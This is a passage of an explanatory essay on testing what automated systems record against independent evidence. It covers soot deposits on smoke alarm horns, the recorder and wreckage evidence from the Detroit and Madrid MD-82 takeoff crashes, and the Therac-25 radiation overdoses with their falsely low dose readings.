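# Checking what automated systems say they did: independent evidence for and against the logs of devices, software and AI agents

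## Soot evidence that a smoke alarm sounded

Many automated systems keep a log, a record of events that the system writes as it runs, but most household smoke alarms do not. After a fatal fire, who pays can depend on whether the alarm sounded. *A Fire Analysis Tool Revisited* (Kennedy, Kennedy and Gorbett, 2004) describes manufacturers, installers and landlords defending multimillion-dollar suits over this question. A smoke alarm consists of a plastic cover, a sensing chamber, a circuit board and a horn. In an ionisation alarm, a trace of radioactive americium keeps a small current flowing through the air in the chamber, and smoke reduces the current. In a photoelectric alarm, smoke scatters a beam of light onto a sensor. In both types, the circuit board then drives the horn.

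For a long time examiners could do little more than test a smoke alarm's electronics. Phelan (2004) points out in *An Investigation of Enhanced Soot Deposition on Smoke Alarm Horns*, a master's thesis at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, that such a test establishes whether the alarm can sound today, which may have no predictable relation to its condition before and during the fire. Heat may have ruined a working alarm, or one in working order may have stayed silent. In a hotel fire that killed twelve people, described in a fire journal in 1983, many guests reported that the battery alarms in their rooms did not go off in obvious smoke, yet government scientists found no malfunction in a sample of those alarms. Fleming and Babrauskas, in *Investigating Smoke Alarm Effectiveness in Fatal Fires*, cite the journal's explanation that the smoke had travelled several floors and its particles had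 clumped on the way, leaving too few to trip an ionisation sensor.

Kennedy and colleagues note that an alarm's horn sometimes fails to sound properly when the electrical signal reaches it. Earlier experimenters had timed alarms by the voltage between two pins on the alarm's chip, which shows when the horn should have sounded. Phelan gave each test alarm its own directional tube and microphone so that he could compare the soot evidence with the actual sound.

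### How a sounding horn collects soot

The horn is a thin metal disc, about 3 cm across in most modern alarms. Current makes it vibrate at up to about 4,000 cycles a second, and the sound leaves through openings in the horn's housing or the alarm's cover. The sound waves shake the smoke particles near the opening, making them collide more often and stick together in larger clumps. The waves also pump air in and out of the opening. The pulses of air break into eddies at its edges and bring more of the clumped soot into contact with the plastic. Worrell and colleagues, who ran the first published tests of the idea, filmed this pulsing with a sheet of laser light in a smoke box.

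A sounding alarm leaves a dark band of soot around the horn opening, or patches at its corners where the air squeezes through. The soot is densest at the rim and thins outward, and the clumps point away from the hole. Drifting smoke also leaves soot there, but in smaller particles that lie in one direction across the opening. Smouldering materials give off tarry droplets instead of dry carbon. These left yellow or brown spots at the horn openings of alarms that sounded, in addition to general staining that also appeared on silent alarms. Phelan left it to future experiments to determine how much of the pattern comes from the clumping and how much from the pumped air.

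In very sooty fires, some of Phelan's silent alarms also acquired a ring of soot around the opening, which a careless examiner could mistake for a sign that the alarm had sounded. These rings sat on the sharp corner of the hole, hung into it, and were at most 0.3 mm wide, while the patterns on alarms that had sounded were at least 0.4 mm wide. Because a difference of 0.1 mm is weak evidence for a lawsuit, Phelan added a second check. A sounding horn pumps smoke into its own chamber, so the soot inside becomes about as dense as the soot outside, whereas the chamber of a silent alarm stays cleaner than its surroundings.

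An older theory, proposed by experts for alarm manufacturers, was that soot on the horn disc of a sounding alarm would form Chladni figures, the patterns that sand makes on a vibrating plate by gathering along the lines that stay still. According to Kennedy and colleagues, a 1999 doctoral thesis by Munger compared three powered alarms with three unpowered ones and found no discernible difference between the discs, and Worrell and colleagues found the figures an inaccurate guide to whether an alarm had sounded. Kennedy's own group found no figures on any disc.

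### The trials and their error rates

In 2001, Worrell and colleagues tested 30 smoke and carbon monoxide alarms in a house fire. The alarms were in pairs, with the battery connected in only one of each pair. They concluded that heavier, clumped soot at the horn opening is a strong sign that an alarm sounded, but they would not conclude from its absence that an alarm had stayed silent. In 2003, after testing two alarm models with eight fuels, they concluded that the absence of this soot pattern was enough to show that an alarm had not sounded, provided the fuel was one that produces the pattern.

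To get more control than a house fire allows, Kennedy and colleagues hung alarms from the lid of a small chamber and burned a very sooty gas flame underneath for 15 minutes. They used 12 powered alarms and 10 unpowered ones. They pooled the results with those of the house fire and reported finding the pattern on all 21 alarms that sounded and on none of the 22 that did not.

Their tables do not quite support that. In the first run, they hung a powered and an unpowered alarm about 10 cm apart, and the unpowered one picked up a lighter version of the pattern, which they attributed to vibration from its neighbour. They counted it as clean in the tally. They also counted as a success a carbon monoxide alarm from the house fire that had too little soot to judge. Worse, when the monitoring equipment had failed to establish whether an alarm sounded, they kept one carbon monoxide alarm that showed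 the pattern and excluded another that did not, so the pattern partly determined which alarms were used to test it. If only alarms with a known history and enough soot are counted, the pattern appeared on roughly 19 of the 19 that sounded and 1 of the 20 that stayed silent. That is still a good result, although most of it comes from tests with a flame chosen for its soot.

Phelan's trial was larger and covered more ordinary fires. His first series used fires modelled on standard alarm tests (polyurethane foam, wood and turpentine). The second exposed alarms to airborne dust, burnt toast, and frying bacon, tortillas and batter. The third burned electrical cable and boxes of paper or plastic cups. The fourth used two bigger fires, one in a cabinet and wall that smouldered before flaming and the other in a section of couch. For these he hung new alarms beside used ones and ones from the cooking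 tests. He identified the visible features that went with sounding and combined them into one rule for "sounded" and another for "did not sound", classing alarms that met neither rule as indeterminate. He then examined 151 alarms without knowing their histories.

Of these, 83 had sounded and 68 had not. The rules correctly identified 55 of the alarms that had sounded and 39 of the silent ones, with no errors, and left the other 57 undecided.

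The absence of errors among the 68 silent alarms is weaker evidence than it appears, because Phelan derived the rules from the same alarms and, after seeing the blind results, adjusted the rule for silence and applied it again. Blinding the examiner does not correct for this. Even at face value, no errors in 68 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of about 4 per cent. At that rate, a finding of "sounded" is about 15 times more probable if the alarm sounded than if it did not. This figure, the likelihood ratio, measures how far a piece of evidence should shift an opinion. The same calculation gives about 16 for a finding of silence. The result was "indeterminate" for 34 per cent of the alarms that sounded and 43 per cent of the silent ones, so that result should barely shift an opinion.

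The combination of features matters because no single feature described here separated all the alarms that sounded from all the silent ones. Under the microscope, some soot was visible on the sheer edge of the opening in 79 of the 83 alarms that sounded, but also in 59 of the 68 silent ones. A band visible to the naked eye on the outside appeared on only 27 of the alarms that sounded, but on none of the silent ones. A microscopic pattern on the inner face appeared on 56 of the alarms that sounded and 6 of the silent ones.

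Phelan also did not measure whether two examiners would agree. Kennedy and colleagues saw starburst patterns in Worrell's published photographs that Worrell's group had not reported, and they took this as a warning about how subjective reading these patterns is.

Later laboratory work found the same basic contrast in a single alarm design. All 36 powered alarms showed the patterns after at least 20 minutes in sooty smoke, and none of the 18 unpowered alarms did. NFPA 921, the fire investigation guide of the US National Fire Protection Association, has adopted this kind of examination as the way to decide whether an alarm sounded. The examiner first checks whether the alarm has too little soot or too much heat damage. If it has either, the examination ends with a finding of "indeterminate".

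### What a clean horn proves

The type of fuel mattered more than anything else in Phelan's blind trial. His counts for each fuel differ from his totals by an alarm or two, but the pattern is clear.

| Fire | Sounding alarms identified | Silent alarms identified |
|---|---|---|
| Couch section, flaming | 15 of 15 | 10 of 12 |
| Polyurethane foam, flaming | 11 of 11 | 7 of 9 |
| Turpentine pool | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
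| Boxes with plastic cups | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Electrical cable, flaming | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Polyurethane foam, smouldering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Cabinet and wall, smouldering then flaming | 11 of 14 | 6 of 12 |
| Wood, flaming | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Electrical cable, smouldering | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Boxes with paper | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Cooking and dust | 0 of 9 | no silent alarms |

The lack of a soot pattern on the horn is evidence that an alarm stayed silent only if sounding would have left one. After a couch fire, a clean horn on an otherwise sooty alarm is good evidence of silence, because all 15 alarms that sounded in such fires had the pattern. After a wood or paper fire, it is almost no evidence. Most real rooms contain foam and plastics, which makes the method more reliable, but the alarm may be far from them. Phelan could identify 76 per cent of the alarms that sounded in the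 room of the fire and 65 per cent of those that sounded in adjacent spaces.

Kennedy and colleagues also accept that the absence of the pattern is evidence of silence only if the air around the alarm was sooty enough. To establish that in a real case, they suggest using eyewitness accounts of the smoke, soot elsewhere in the building, and perhaps a computer model of the fire. But if the survivor who says the alarm never sounded is also the one who describes the smoke as thick and black, the soot argument for silence depends on the same memory it is meant to test. Soot on the alarm's own cover, a centimetre or two from the horn, is better evidence of how sooty the air was.

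Handling can also make an alarm that sounded look as if it did not. The soot pattern is easiest to see on the outer face of the opening, but that is also where people are most likely to rub it off, and Phelan warns that even standard evidence procedures can disturb it. The inner face is better protected. Havey and colleagues tested 60 sooted alarms with running water, standing water, canned test smoke and a push of the test button, and found that the dry soot from flaming fires was easier to remove than the tarry residue from smouldering ones. The 2014 edition of NFPA 921, as quoted by Fleming and Babrauskas, tells investigators to photograph the alarm in place and then leave it alone, without applying power, inserting or removing a battery, or pressing the test button.

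Soot patterns can survive high heat. An alarm from Kennedy's tests kept its pattern through half an hour in a furnace that reached 223 °C, well above the 139 °C at which another alarm had fallen off its mounting. In later furnace tests, patterns on plastic parts lasted until discolouration hid them at around 335 to 350 °C, and soot on the metal disc lasted past 450 °C. Melted plastic can still flow over the opening and cover all the soot. When the same researchers heated alarms on a ceiling until the alarms fell, the battery fell out first every time, so an empty battery compartment in the debris is poor evidence that somebody had disabled the alarm.

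Earlier exposure to cooking fumes made little difference in Phelan's tests. In the small room of his larger fires, he identified all 15 alarms that sounded, both new and exposed. This result does not cover alarms that had already sounded in a smaller but sooty fire, where an examiner might mistake the old soot pattern for a new one. Horn design made a moderate difference, as he identified between 59 and 80 per cent of sounding alarms across the four main designs. The two alarms he could not read after smouldering foam both had the horn mounted apart from the cover. The later laboratory work used that general type but did find deposits after smouldering foam, including a thin ring on the underside of the disc.

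The neighbouring alarm that vibrated in Kennedy's work remains a problem for homes where a smoke alarm and a carbon monoxide alarm of the same make are side by side. Phelan hung powered and unpowered alarms next to each other, and his final rules never wrongly classified an alarm as having sounded. Still, an investigator who finds two alarms close together should examine both and be slow to conclude that the one with the fainter pattern sounded.

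### Sounding, being heard and sounding in time

Survivors often report that they heard no alarm, and Kennedy and colleagues observe that lawyers then question their memory, their state of mind and sometimes their honesty. Such a report is weak evidence that the alarm was silent, because somebody asleep behind a closed door may miss an alarm that sounds for ten minutes. A report of hearing the alarm is stronger evidence, though a neighbour may have heard a different one in the same building. Sleep, fright or a financial interest can distort memory, while soot evidence can fail because the smoke was thin or somebody handled the alarm roughly. These causes are mostly unrelated, so agreement between memory and soot is good evidence. If a survivor heard nothing but the horn has a clear soot pattern, the alarm most likely sounded and the survivor did not hear it.

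Investigators have sometimes ignored both kinds of evidence. After four people died in a Baltimore rowhouse in 2010, the fire chief could not explain why no trace of the home's alarms remained, although a survivor had told relatives that he heard one. Fleming and Babrauskas urged the department to search again, and the next day it announced that two activated alarms had been in the house. In a fire that the US Fire Administration described in 1987, a witness near the front door saw heavy smoke around the alarm but did not hear it. The investigators decided that the smoke could not have reached the alarm, because they knew it had responded to a burning towel earlier. Fleming and Babrauskas think the witness was right. An alarm that reacts to the fine particles from a flaming towel may miss the coarser ones from a smouldering fire.

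Soot deposits can help show whether the horn sounded in smoke, but not whether anyone was awake, near enough and clear-headed enough to respond. Knott Laboratory (2019), a forensic consultancy, is therefore wrong to say on its website that the deposits make it easy to settle whether the alarm alerted the occupant. Carbon monoxide may have left a person confused by the time the horn starts. Fleming and Babrauskas cite research that found the gas becomes dangerous 50 to 100 minutes into a smouldering fire in a closed room, while furniture smoulders for 88 minutes on average before it flames.

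Investigators can't tell from the soot how long an alarm sounded, either. Alarms that sounded for as little as a minute in Phelan's flaming fires had readable patterns, while some that sounded for nearly an hour over smouldering materials did not. Longer sounding thickens the deposit, but the fuel has a much larger effect.

Calculating when an alarm would have sounded is a poor substitute for soot evidence. *Evaluation of Smoke Detector Response Estimation Methods* (Geiman, 2003) compared estimates from standard methods with alarm times measured in experiments. For smouldering fires, the best estimates were 20 to 60 per cent too early, and for flaming fires, estimates 100 to 1,000 per cent too late were common. An expert who testifies that an alarm would have sounded four minutes after ignition may therefore be wrong by more than the time it takes to leave a house.

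This matters because many people die in homes where the alarm worked. Fleming and Babrauskas cite national figures of about 1,020 such deaths a year in the United States. They say fire officials usually guess that alarms operated in 5 to 10 per cent of fatal fires, when the true figure is almost 40 per cent. They blame ionisation alarms for responding late to smouldering fires, and campaign for photoelectric ones. They may be partly right, but the difference between the two types is less clear than they suggest. Cleary (2009), in *Results from a Full-scale Smoke Alarm Sensitivity Study*, found that the burning chair's material, how it ignited, the room size and the airflow all changed the response, and that photoelectric alarms did not always do better in smouldering fires.

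A 2004 fire in Dennis, Massachusetts, killed a family of five in one half of a duplex. Officials held up an alarm without a battery, which they had found in the unoccupied half, and blamed the deaths on the lack of working alarms. Nobody had found an alarm in the burnt half. The landlord then produced an affidavit that the alarms had worked some months earlier, and relatives recalled one going off during cooking at a party a few weeks before the fire. Like an electrical test, that evidence concerns whether the alarm could sound, not whether it sounded during the fire. The parents had apparently woken and tried to reach their children, which fits either an alarm that sounded too late or no alarm at all. If the horn had survived with a clear soot pattern showing that it had sounded, it would have refuted the officials' account, but not settled whether the alarm sounded too late.

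## Cockpit recordings and takeoff warnings that did not sound

A smoke alarm's horn can leave evidence in the soot around it. An airliner's warning leaves no such trace on its loudspeaker, but the cockpit voice recorder is running when the warning should sound. It stores sound from a cockpit microphone and the pilots' radio channels. A separate flight data recorder stores measurements such as airspeed, heading and flap angle. Investigators relied on both recorders after two McDonnell Douglas MD-82 airliners took off with their wings wrongly set. Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed at Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people aboard and two on the ground. Spanair flight 5022 crashed at Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 aboard.

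To fly at takeoff speed, an MD-82 needs its slats extended from the front of the wing and usually its flaps extended from the back. One handle controls both. If the pilots push the throttles forward while either is in the wrong position, a horn sounds and an automated voice names the fault ("flaps" or "slats"). This warning did not sound on either flight.

### The flap position at Detroit

Two Northwest first officers watched flight 255 from other aircraft and said its flaps were out. One was next in line for takeoff. The other was parked about 45 metres from the runway and testified that the slats were out too. Neither could say how far the flaps were extended. The sun had set eleven minutes earlier, and one officer remarked that extended flaps were normal, so her memory may have been based partly on what she expected to see.

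The flight data contradicted them. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the recorder showed the flaps and slats retracted from the time the aircraft left the gate until it crashed, with the handle in the matching position. But the unit that fed the recorder was out of calibration, and the recorded heading during the takeoff run was 27 to 28 degrees on a runway that pointed to about 34. Investigators tested the unit on a bench, worked out a correction and checked the corrected data against known values. The corrected heading was 32 to 33 degrees. The corrected flap angles from the previous landing were 15.1, 27.3 and 39.3 degrees, close to the handle's fixed settings of 15, 28 and 40. For retracted flaps the correction was only about 0.03 degrees, so the error could not have hidden a normal takeoff setting.

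The log also had a gap of about a minute just before takeoff, because setting the parking brake cut the recorder's power. The flap and slat readings were the same before and after the gap and did not change during the takeoff run.

The recorder stored the aircraft's nose-up angle on two channels, which disagreed, and investigators used physical evidence to choose between them. During the last three seconds on the runway, one channel gave 12.4 to 13.2 degrees and the other 10.8 to 11.3. An MD-82's tail hits the ground at about 11.7 degrees. Investigators found no scrape on the runway or the tail bumper, so they used the lower figures.

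The flight guidance computers had also logged a "flap handle failure" on nearly every flight in their memories. Because the message appeared on so many uneventful flights, it is hardly evidence of what went wrong on the fatal one. The NTSB established that the discrepancy behind it would not have affected the flaps or the takeoff warning.

The aircraft's flight provided a check on the flap reading. On the voice recording, the stick shaker, which rattles the control column as a stall approaches, starts at liftoff and continues to the end. The aircraft would have stalled at about 121 knots with the planned settings and at about 170 with flaps and slats retracted. It was flying at 169 to 184 knots, which is near a stall only if they were retracted. The stall warning is not wholly independent of the flap reading, because its computers also take information from the flap sensors. The climb is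 better evidence. A correctly set aircraft would have cleared the light pole beyond the runway by about 180 metres. Investigators calculated from the recorded speeds and attitudes that an aircraft with flaps and slats retracted would reach the pole at a height of 12.5 metres, and Flight 255 hit it at about 11 metres.

The evidence from the wreckage was less consistent. Several slat tracks had dents where the rollers would sit with the slats fully extended, and the hydraulic cylinders that move the flaps were at different lengths because their lines had broken. The NTSB gave most weight to the earliest damage, which occurred when the aircraft struck the light pole and lost about 5 metres of its outer left wing. The broken slat cables in that piece lined up with each other, and with the break in the wing, only when the slats were retracted. With the slats extended, the cable breaks were 39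 cm apart. In normal operation the flaps cannot extend before the slats do, so the flaps must have been retracted as well.

Dents in the flap tracks also indicated that the flaps were retracted, although the dents were made later in the crash. Investigators considered whether the flaps had been extended and the airflow had pushed them back after the aircraft hit a building and lost hydraulic pressure. But the flaps needed six seconds to retract, and they tore off at an embankment only 1.5 seconds after the aircraft hit the building. The flap handle's pin had also stamped a round mark in the "up" position of its track.

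The pilots' recorded conversation shows how this could happen. Neither pilot called for the taxi checklist, whose first item is the flaps. At the start of the takeoff run they could not engage the automatic throttle, because they had also missed another item on that list. Together, this evidence is much stronger than two glimpses of a passing aircraft at dusk.

### When silence is evidence

The recording contains no takeoff warning, but that alone would prove little if the microphone had failed or engine noise had drowned out the horn. The same problem arose with clean smoke alarm horns.

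At Detroit the cockpit microphone was working. It picked up switch clicks, the release of the parking brake, the engines speeding up and the nose gear strut extending as weight came off it. The NTSB rated the sound quality excellent. The only gap in the recording lasted a third of a second, at a splice in the tape almost nine minutes before the takeoff run.

The warning would also have been audible on the recording. It would have come from the same unit and cockpit loudspeakers as a spoken stall alarm, which the microphone picked up four times after liftoff with the engines at takeoff power. The stall alarm is stronger evidence than the clicks because it shows that the loudspeakers worked and that the microphone could pick them up over the engine noise.

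Finally, the warning should have sounded, because moving either throttle forward by about 5 cm was meant to trigger it and the pilots had moved both much further. The horn and voice should have repeated for roughly half a minute before the nose lifted. Investigators could therefore be confident that no warning had reached the cockpit, although they could not tell why from its absence alone.

Some Northwest pilots had been drawing a riskier conclusion from silence. After setting the aircraft for takeoff, they would briefly advance a throttle while taxiing, and if no warning sounded, they concluded that the settings were correct, although a failed warning system would also have been silent. The NTSB pointed out that to test the system, a pilot has to advance the throttles with something deliberately set wrong.

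### One voice instead of two

The stall alarms also helped explain the missing takeoff warning. A single box, the central aural warning unit, produced all the spoken warnings on the MD-82. It contained three power supplies, and the takeoff warning depended on supply 2. The stall alarm had a backup, with one voice running from supply 2 and the other from supply 3.

Both voices belonged to the same woman, but the manufacturer had stored a different recording of her saying "stall" for each. When both worked, one trailed the other slightly and pilots heard an echo, but the cockpit recording from flight 255 had none.

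Investigators plotted the frequencies in the recorded words over time. The word from supply 3 had an almost level pitch, falling from 471 to 428 hertz in 0.37 seconds. The word from supply 2 fell much more steeply, from 587 to 418 hertz in 0.32 seconds. To check the comparison in an aircraft, the investigators installed the accident unit in another Northwest MD-82 and recorded its stall warning on that aircraft's voice recorder, first with all three power circuits connected and then with each disconnected in turn. The alarms from flight 255 contained only the voice with the almost level pitch.

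The takeoff warning and one stall voice were both missing, and both needed supply 2, so its loss would explain both silences. Two unrelated faults could also explain them, but that would have been a considerable coincidence, especially as the unit passed every test afterwards. The takeoff warning worked repeatedly in the second aircraft. Like an electrical test of a smoke alarm after a fire, the tests showed that the unit could sound but not that it had power at Detroit.

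### Lamp filaments

Each stall voice had a matching warning light in front of one of the pilots. In the tests, cutting power to supply 2 put out the captain's light but not the first officer's. If investigators could tell which lights were on during the crash, they could check supply 2 without relying on the sound recording.

The filament in an ordinary bulb is a fine coil of tungsten. A violent jolt can stretch the coil while it is hot, because the metal is then soft. Cold tungsten is brittle, so the coil tends to keep its shape or snap without much stretching.

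Each light contained two bulbs. The NTSB laboratory found stretched filaments in both of the first officer's bulbs, one of which had broken. The captain's bulbs were intact and showed no significant stretching. This fits the sound analysis, which implied that only the first officer's light was on during the crash. Misreading a pitch plot would not make misreading a filament more likely, so the agreement is some evidence that both readings are right.

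The two findings differ in strength. A stretched filament is good evidence that the bulb was hot, but an intact, unstretched one may mean either that the bulb was off or that it was on and the jolt was too weak to deform the filament. The crash destroyed the left side of the cockpit, where the captain sat, which makes a weak jolt less likely, but the force on a small bulb also depends on how it is mounted. None of the captain's filaments had a brittle break, which would have supported the finding that those bulbs were off.

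Filaments also show only whether a lamp was lit at the moment of a damaging impact. The voice recording contains seven impact sounds in just over five seconds, and between impacts a crash can cut power to a lamp or light it through a short circuit. The lamps at Detroit gave only indirect evidence, through the shared power supply, of whether the takeoff warning had been working on the runway half a minute earlier.

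The method does not work on light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which have no filament. Where LEDs have replaced bulbs, investigators need another way to tell whether a warning light was on, such as a recording of its electrical signal, which is itself a log that needs checking.

### Why the power failed

The warning unit had a fail light. After an internal fault, a relay in the unit latched and kept the light on until a technician reset it. Investigators found the relay unlatched, which was evidence against an internal fault but not against a loss of outside power. When they disconnected the incoming power to supply 2 on a similar aircraft, the fail light did not come on. The manufacturer had wrongly concluded that it would, in a safety analysis approved by the Federal Aviation Administration. The pilots of flight 255 could therefore have seen an unlit fail light even though their takeoff warning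 was not working.

The wider electrical circuit that fed supply 2 had evidently been working, because a failure there would have disabled other instruments and left signs in the flight data. The wire from the circuit breaker to the warning unit was intact. By elimination, the NTSB placed the interruption at the breaker, called P-40 after its position on the panel. The crash had damaged the breaker too badly for investigators to determine its earlier condition.

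The power had probably failed within the previous two hours or so. Another first officer, riding in the cockpit earlier that day, remembered hearing "flaps, flaps" as the captain added thrust to turn off the runway at Saginaw, Michigan. He did not remember the horn that should have come before the words. The estimate depends on one man's incomplete memory, although he had little reason to invent it.

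The NTSB was left with three possible explanations:

- Somebody had opened the breaker on purpose, perhaps to stop a nuisance warning. The half-hour voice recording contained no such warning, and there was no evidence that anyone had touched the breaker.
- A brief overload had tripped it and the pilots had not noticed. The breaker was behind the captain's seat, and the first officer's check of the panels there took no more than two seconds. A worn patch on another wire attached to the breaker caused a short circuit in an initial test, but under the microscope it showed no sign of electrical arcing.
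- The breaker had looked closed but had not conducted. Of 19 breakers that investigators took from the same circuits on other Northwest MD-82s, three stopped conducting after they had been opened and closed several times, although X-rays showed their contacts apparently touching. One had dirt between its contacts, and a thin film was the likely cause in the others. The contact from flight 255 had some of the heaviest tarnish of any examined.

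The third explanation has the most laboratory support, but the fault typically appears when somebody opens a breaker and closes it again. The maker's staff knew of no closed, conducting breaker that had suddenly stopped conducting without tripping, though several pilots testified that they had revived dead equipment by resetting its breaker. The NTSB did not choose among the three explanations and said in its statement of probable cause that the reason for the loss of power could not be determined.

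Investigators had also considered a relay called R2-5. The takeoff warning has to be off in flight, and this relay disconnects it when the nose leg extends. The relay worked when they tested it, but the nose-leg switch that controlled it was missing from the wreckage. The same switch signalled to the flight data recorder whether the aircraft was on the ground. Because the recorder had stopped when the pilots set the parking brake, as it should on the ground, the NTSB concluded that the switch had been working. Twenty-one years later, the R2-5 relay was the main suspected cause of the warning's failure to sound at Madrid.

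### The overheating probe at Madrid

Flight 5022 first left the gate with a fault that seemed unrelated to the flaps. A probe that measures outside air temperature was reading far too high, so the pilots taxied back. La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*, which summarises the provisional findings of Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, gives the reading as 104 °C. The probe has a heater that should run only in flight, and the reading indicated that the heater was running on the ground.

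Technicians disconnected the heater's circuit, Z-29, and released the aircraft under the list of faults it was allowed to fly with. They did this without finding the cause, according to *Conclusiones Spanair Congreso 21 04 2021* (2021), a set of conference conclusions on the accident. Lacagnina (2012), drawing on the final report, writes that the pilots taxied out again after an hour's delay, skipped important checklist items and did not extend the flaps or slats.

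The R2-5 relay served both the probe heater and the takeoff warning. In flight, it should let the heater run and keep the warning off, and on the ground it should do the opposite. A relay stuck in its flight position would therefore heat the probe of a parked aircraft and silence its takeoff warning. The hot probe was evidence of a possible fault in the takeoff warning system, which nobody had been examining.

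The accident summary *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* refers to many earlier cases around the world in which investigators had linked failed takeoff warnings to faulty probe heating, and attributes the link to the shared relay. These cases make the explanation plausible. But to judge how strongly a hot probe suggests a failed warning, one would also need to count the aircraft with hot probes whose warnings still worked.

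CIAIAC said provisionally that the two faults "could be related to a possible malfunction of the R2-5 relay", as quoted by La Voz de Lanzarote. Specialists analysed the relay in June 2009, October 2010 and March 2011 for CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008*, which was completed almost three years after the crash. The investigation also covered the sounds of the stall warning and the lights that indicate the position of the slats. It still found that the reason for the takeoff warning's failure "could not be reliably established", according to Aviation Safety Network. The *Revisión Independiente* (2012) by COPAC, Spain's professional body for airline pilots, argued more generally that the report did not meet the purpose of an accident investigation.

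CIAIAC's caution about the relay was reasonable. A relay serving several circuits has separate contacts for them, and one may stick while another still works. The heater could also have been faulty. At Detroit, the missing stall voice came within seconds of the silent takeoff and showed that supply 2 was dead. At Madrid, the hot probe was evidence about the relay before the aircraft went back for repair, but once technicians had disconnected the heater, the temperature reading could no longer show whether the relay was stuck. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* reports that a recorder fault also corrupted some of the flight data.

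Testing the takeoff warning after the repair, with the flaps still retracted, would have been a more direct check than the probe. After Detroit, McDonnell Douglas had recommended such a test before every flight. If the warning had stayed silent, the technicians would have known that it was not working, whatever the cause. Hearing it would have confirmed only that it worked at the gate, because an intermittent relay could still have failed before takeoff.

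## Patients' injuries and the dose display of the Therac-25

The pilots at Detroit and Madrid heard no warning when they should have. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, did get a dose reading, but in the best-documented accidents it was a tiny fraction of what the patient had received. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made it, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that there was no official accident inquiry like those that followed the air crashes. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits and government files.

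The Therac-25 produced a narrow beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets swept the beam across the treatment area to spread the dose. For deeper ones, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment, along with a detector to measure the dose. If the machine used the X-ray current when the X-ray equipment was not in place, the patient would get a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software.

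Hospitals at the time measured radiation doses in rads. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people exposed.

### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. He was due to receive 180 rads of electrons. The operator, at a terminal outside the shielded treatment room, typed "x" for X-rays, which most patients received. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings. The screen displayed "verified" and then "beam ready". She turned on the beam, and after a moment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause".

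A sheet attached to the machine explained Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The dose display showed only 6 of the 202 monitor units requested (the machine's own measure of dose), which seemed to indicate an underdose. After a pause, an operator could resume treatment by pressing "P" for "proceed". Such stops were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days there were about 40 faults that staff attributed to underdoses. The Tyler operator pressed "P", and the machine stopped again with the same message and the same low reading.

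At the first burst, the patient felt a thump and heat, like an electric shock or hot coffee poured on his back, and heard a buzzing sound. He knew from earlier treatments that this was wrong and was getting up when the second burst came. It felt as though his arm was being shocked and his hand was leaving his body. He pounded on the door until the operator opened it. She had not known he was in trouble, because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged.

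His account showed that something had hit him twice during treatment, which matched the operator's two attempts, but it did not show what had hit him. A doctor saw intense reddening and suspected an electric shock. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, found the machine correctly calibrated, and staff used it for the rest of the day.

Two AECL engineers then tested the machine for a day without producing a Malfunction 54, and suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm found no grounding problem and reported that the machine did not appear able to shock a patient. This removed the main alternative explanation for the man's injury, so it should have made an overdose seem more likely. The centre instead took it as reassurance and resumed treatments on 7 April.

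Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and then the patient moaning. He said he had felt fire on the side of his face, seen a flash of light and heard a sizzle like frying eggs. He died three weeks later, and an autopsy found an acute high-dose radiation injury to his brain. The first patient, by then paralysed in both legs and his left arm, died five months after his accident.

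### Why the display read low

The detectors in the Therac-25 were ion chambers, which contain gas between two electrodes. Radiation splits the gas into charged particles, and the electrodes collect the charge, which is normally proportional to the dose. In a very intense beam, many of the particles recombine before they reach the electrodes, so the measured charge is too low for the dose. This effect is called saturation. Leveson and Turner attribute the low readings to saturation by a concentrated beam at the current used for X-rays.

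At Tyler, 202 monitor units corresponded to 180 rads, so a reading of 6 implied about 5 rads. Later simulations of the first accident gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads over an area about 1 cm across, more than a thousand times the dose implied by the display.

The reading contained a clue that the dose was abnormal. When clinics simulated the fault, the beam ran for about 0.3 seconds before the machine cut it off. If the beam ran that long at Tyler, the machine registered 6 units at a rate of 1,200 a minute, whereas a sample screen from another Therac-25 shows a prescribed rate of 200. Even the saturated chambers may therefore have registered an unusually fast dose, but the operator saw only a small total, which a treatment that stopped early would also produce.

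The error made a second overdose more likely, because a low total gave the operator a reason to continue. According to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) memorandum, the software did not warn operators when the chambers were saturated.

The display was no better guide in the other accidents for which a reading is known.

| Accident | Dose display | Later dose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | No printed record | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads |
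| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "No dose", five times | 13,000–17,000 rads |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Not known | Much less than in the later Yakima accident |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 6 of 202 monitor units, twice | 16,500–25,000 rads |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Not known | 25,000 rads, measured in a simulation |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Only 7 rads from two earlier test exposures | 8,000–10,000 rads |

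Saturation does not explain every row. In the second Yakima accident, the turntable was in a position meant only for using a light to line up the patient. No beam was supposed to be on in that position, so it had no ion chamber and the machine could not measure the dose.

### Reproducing the fault

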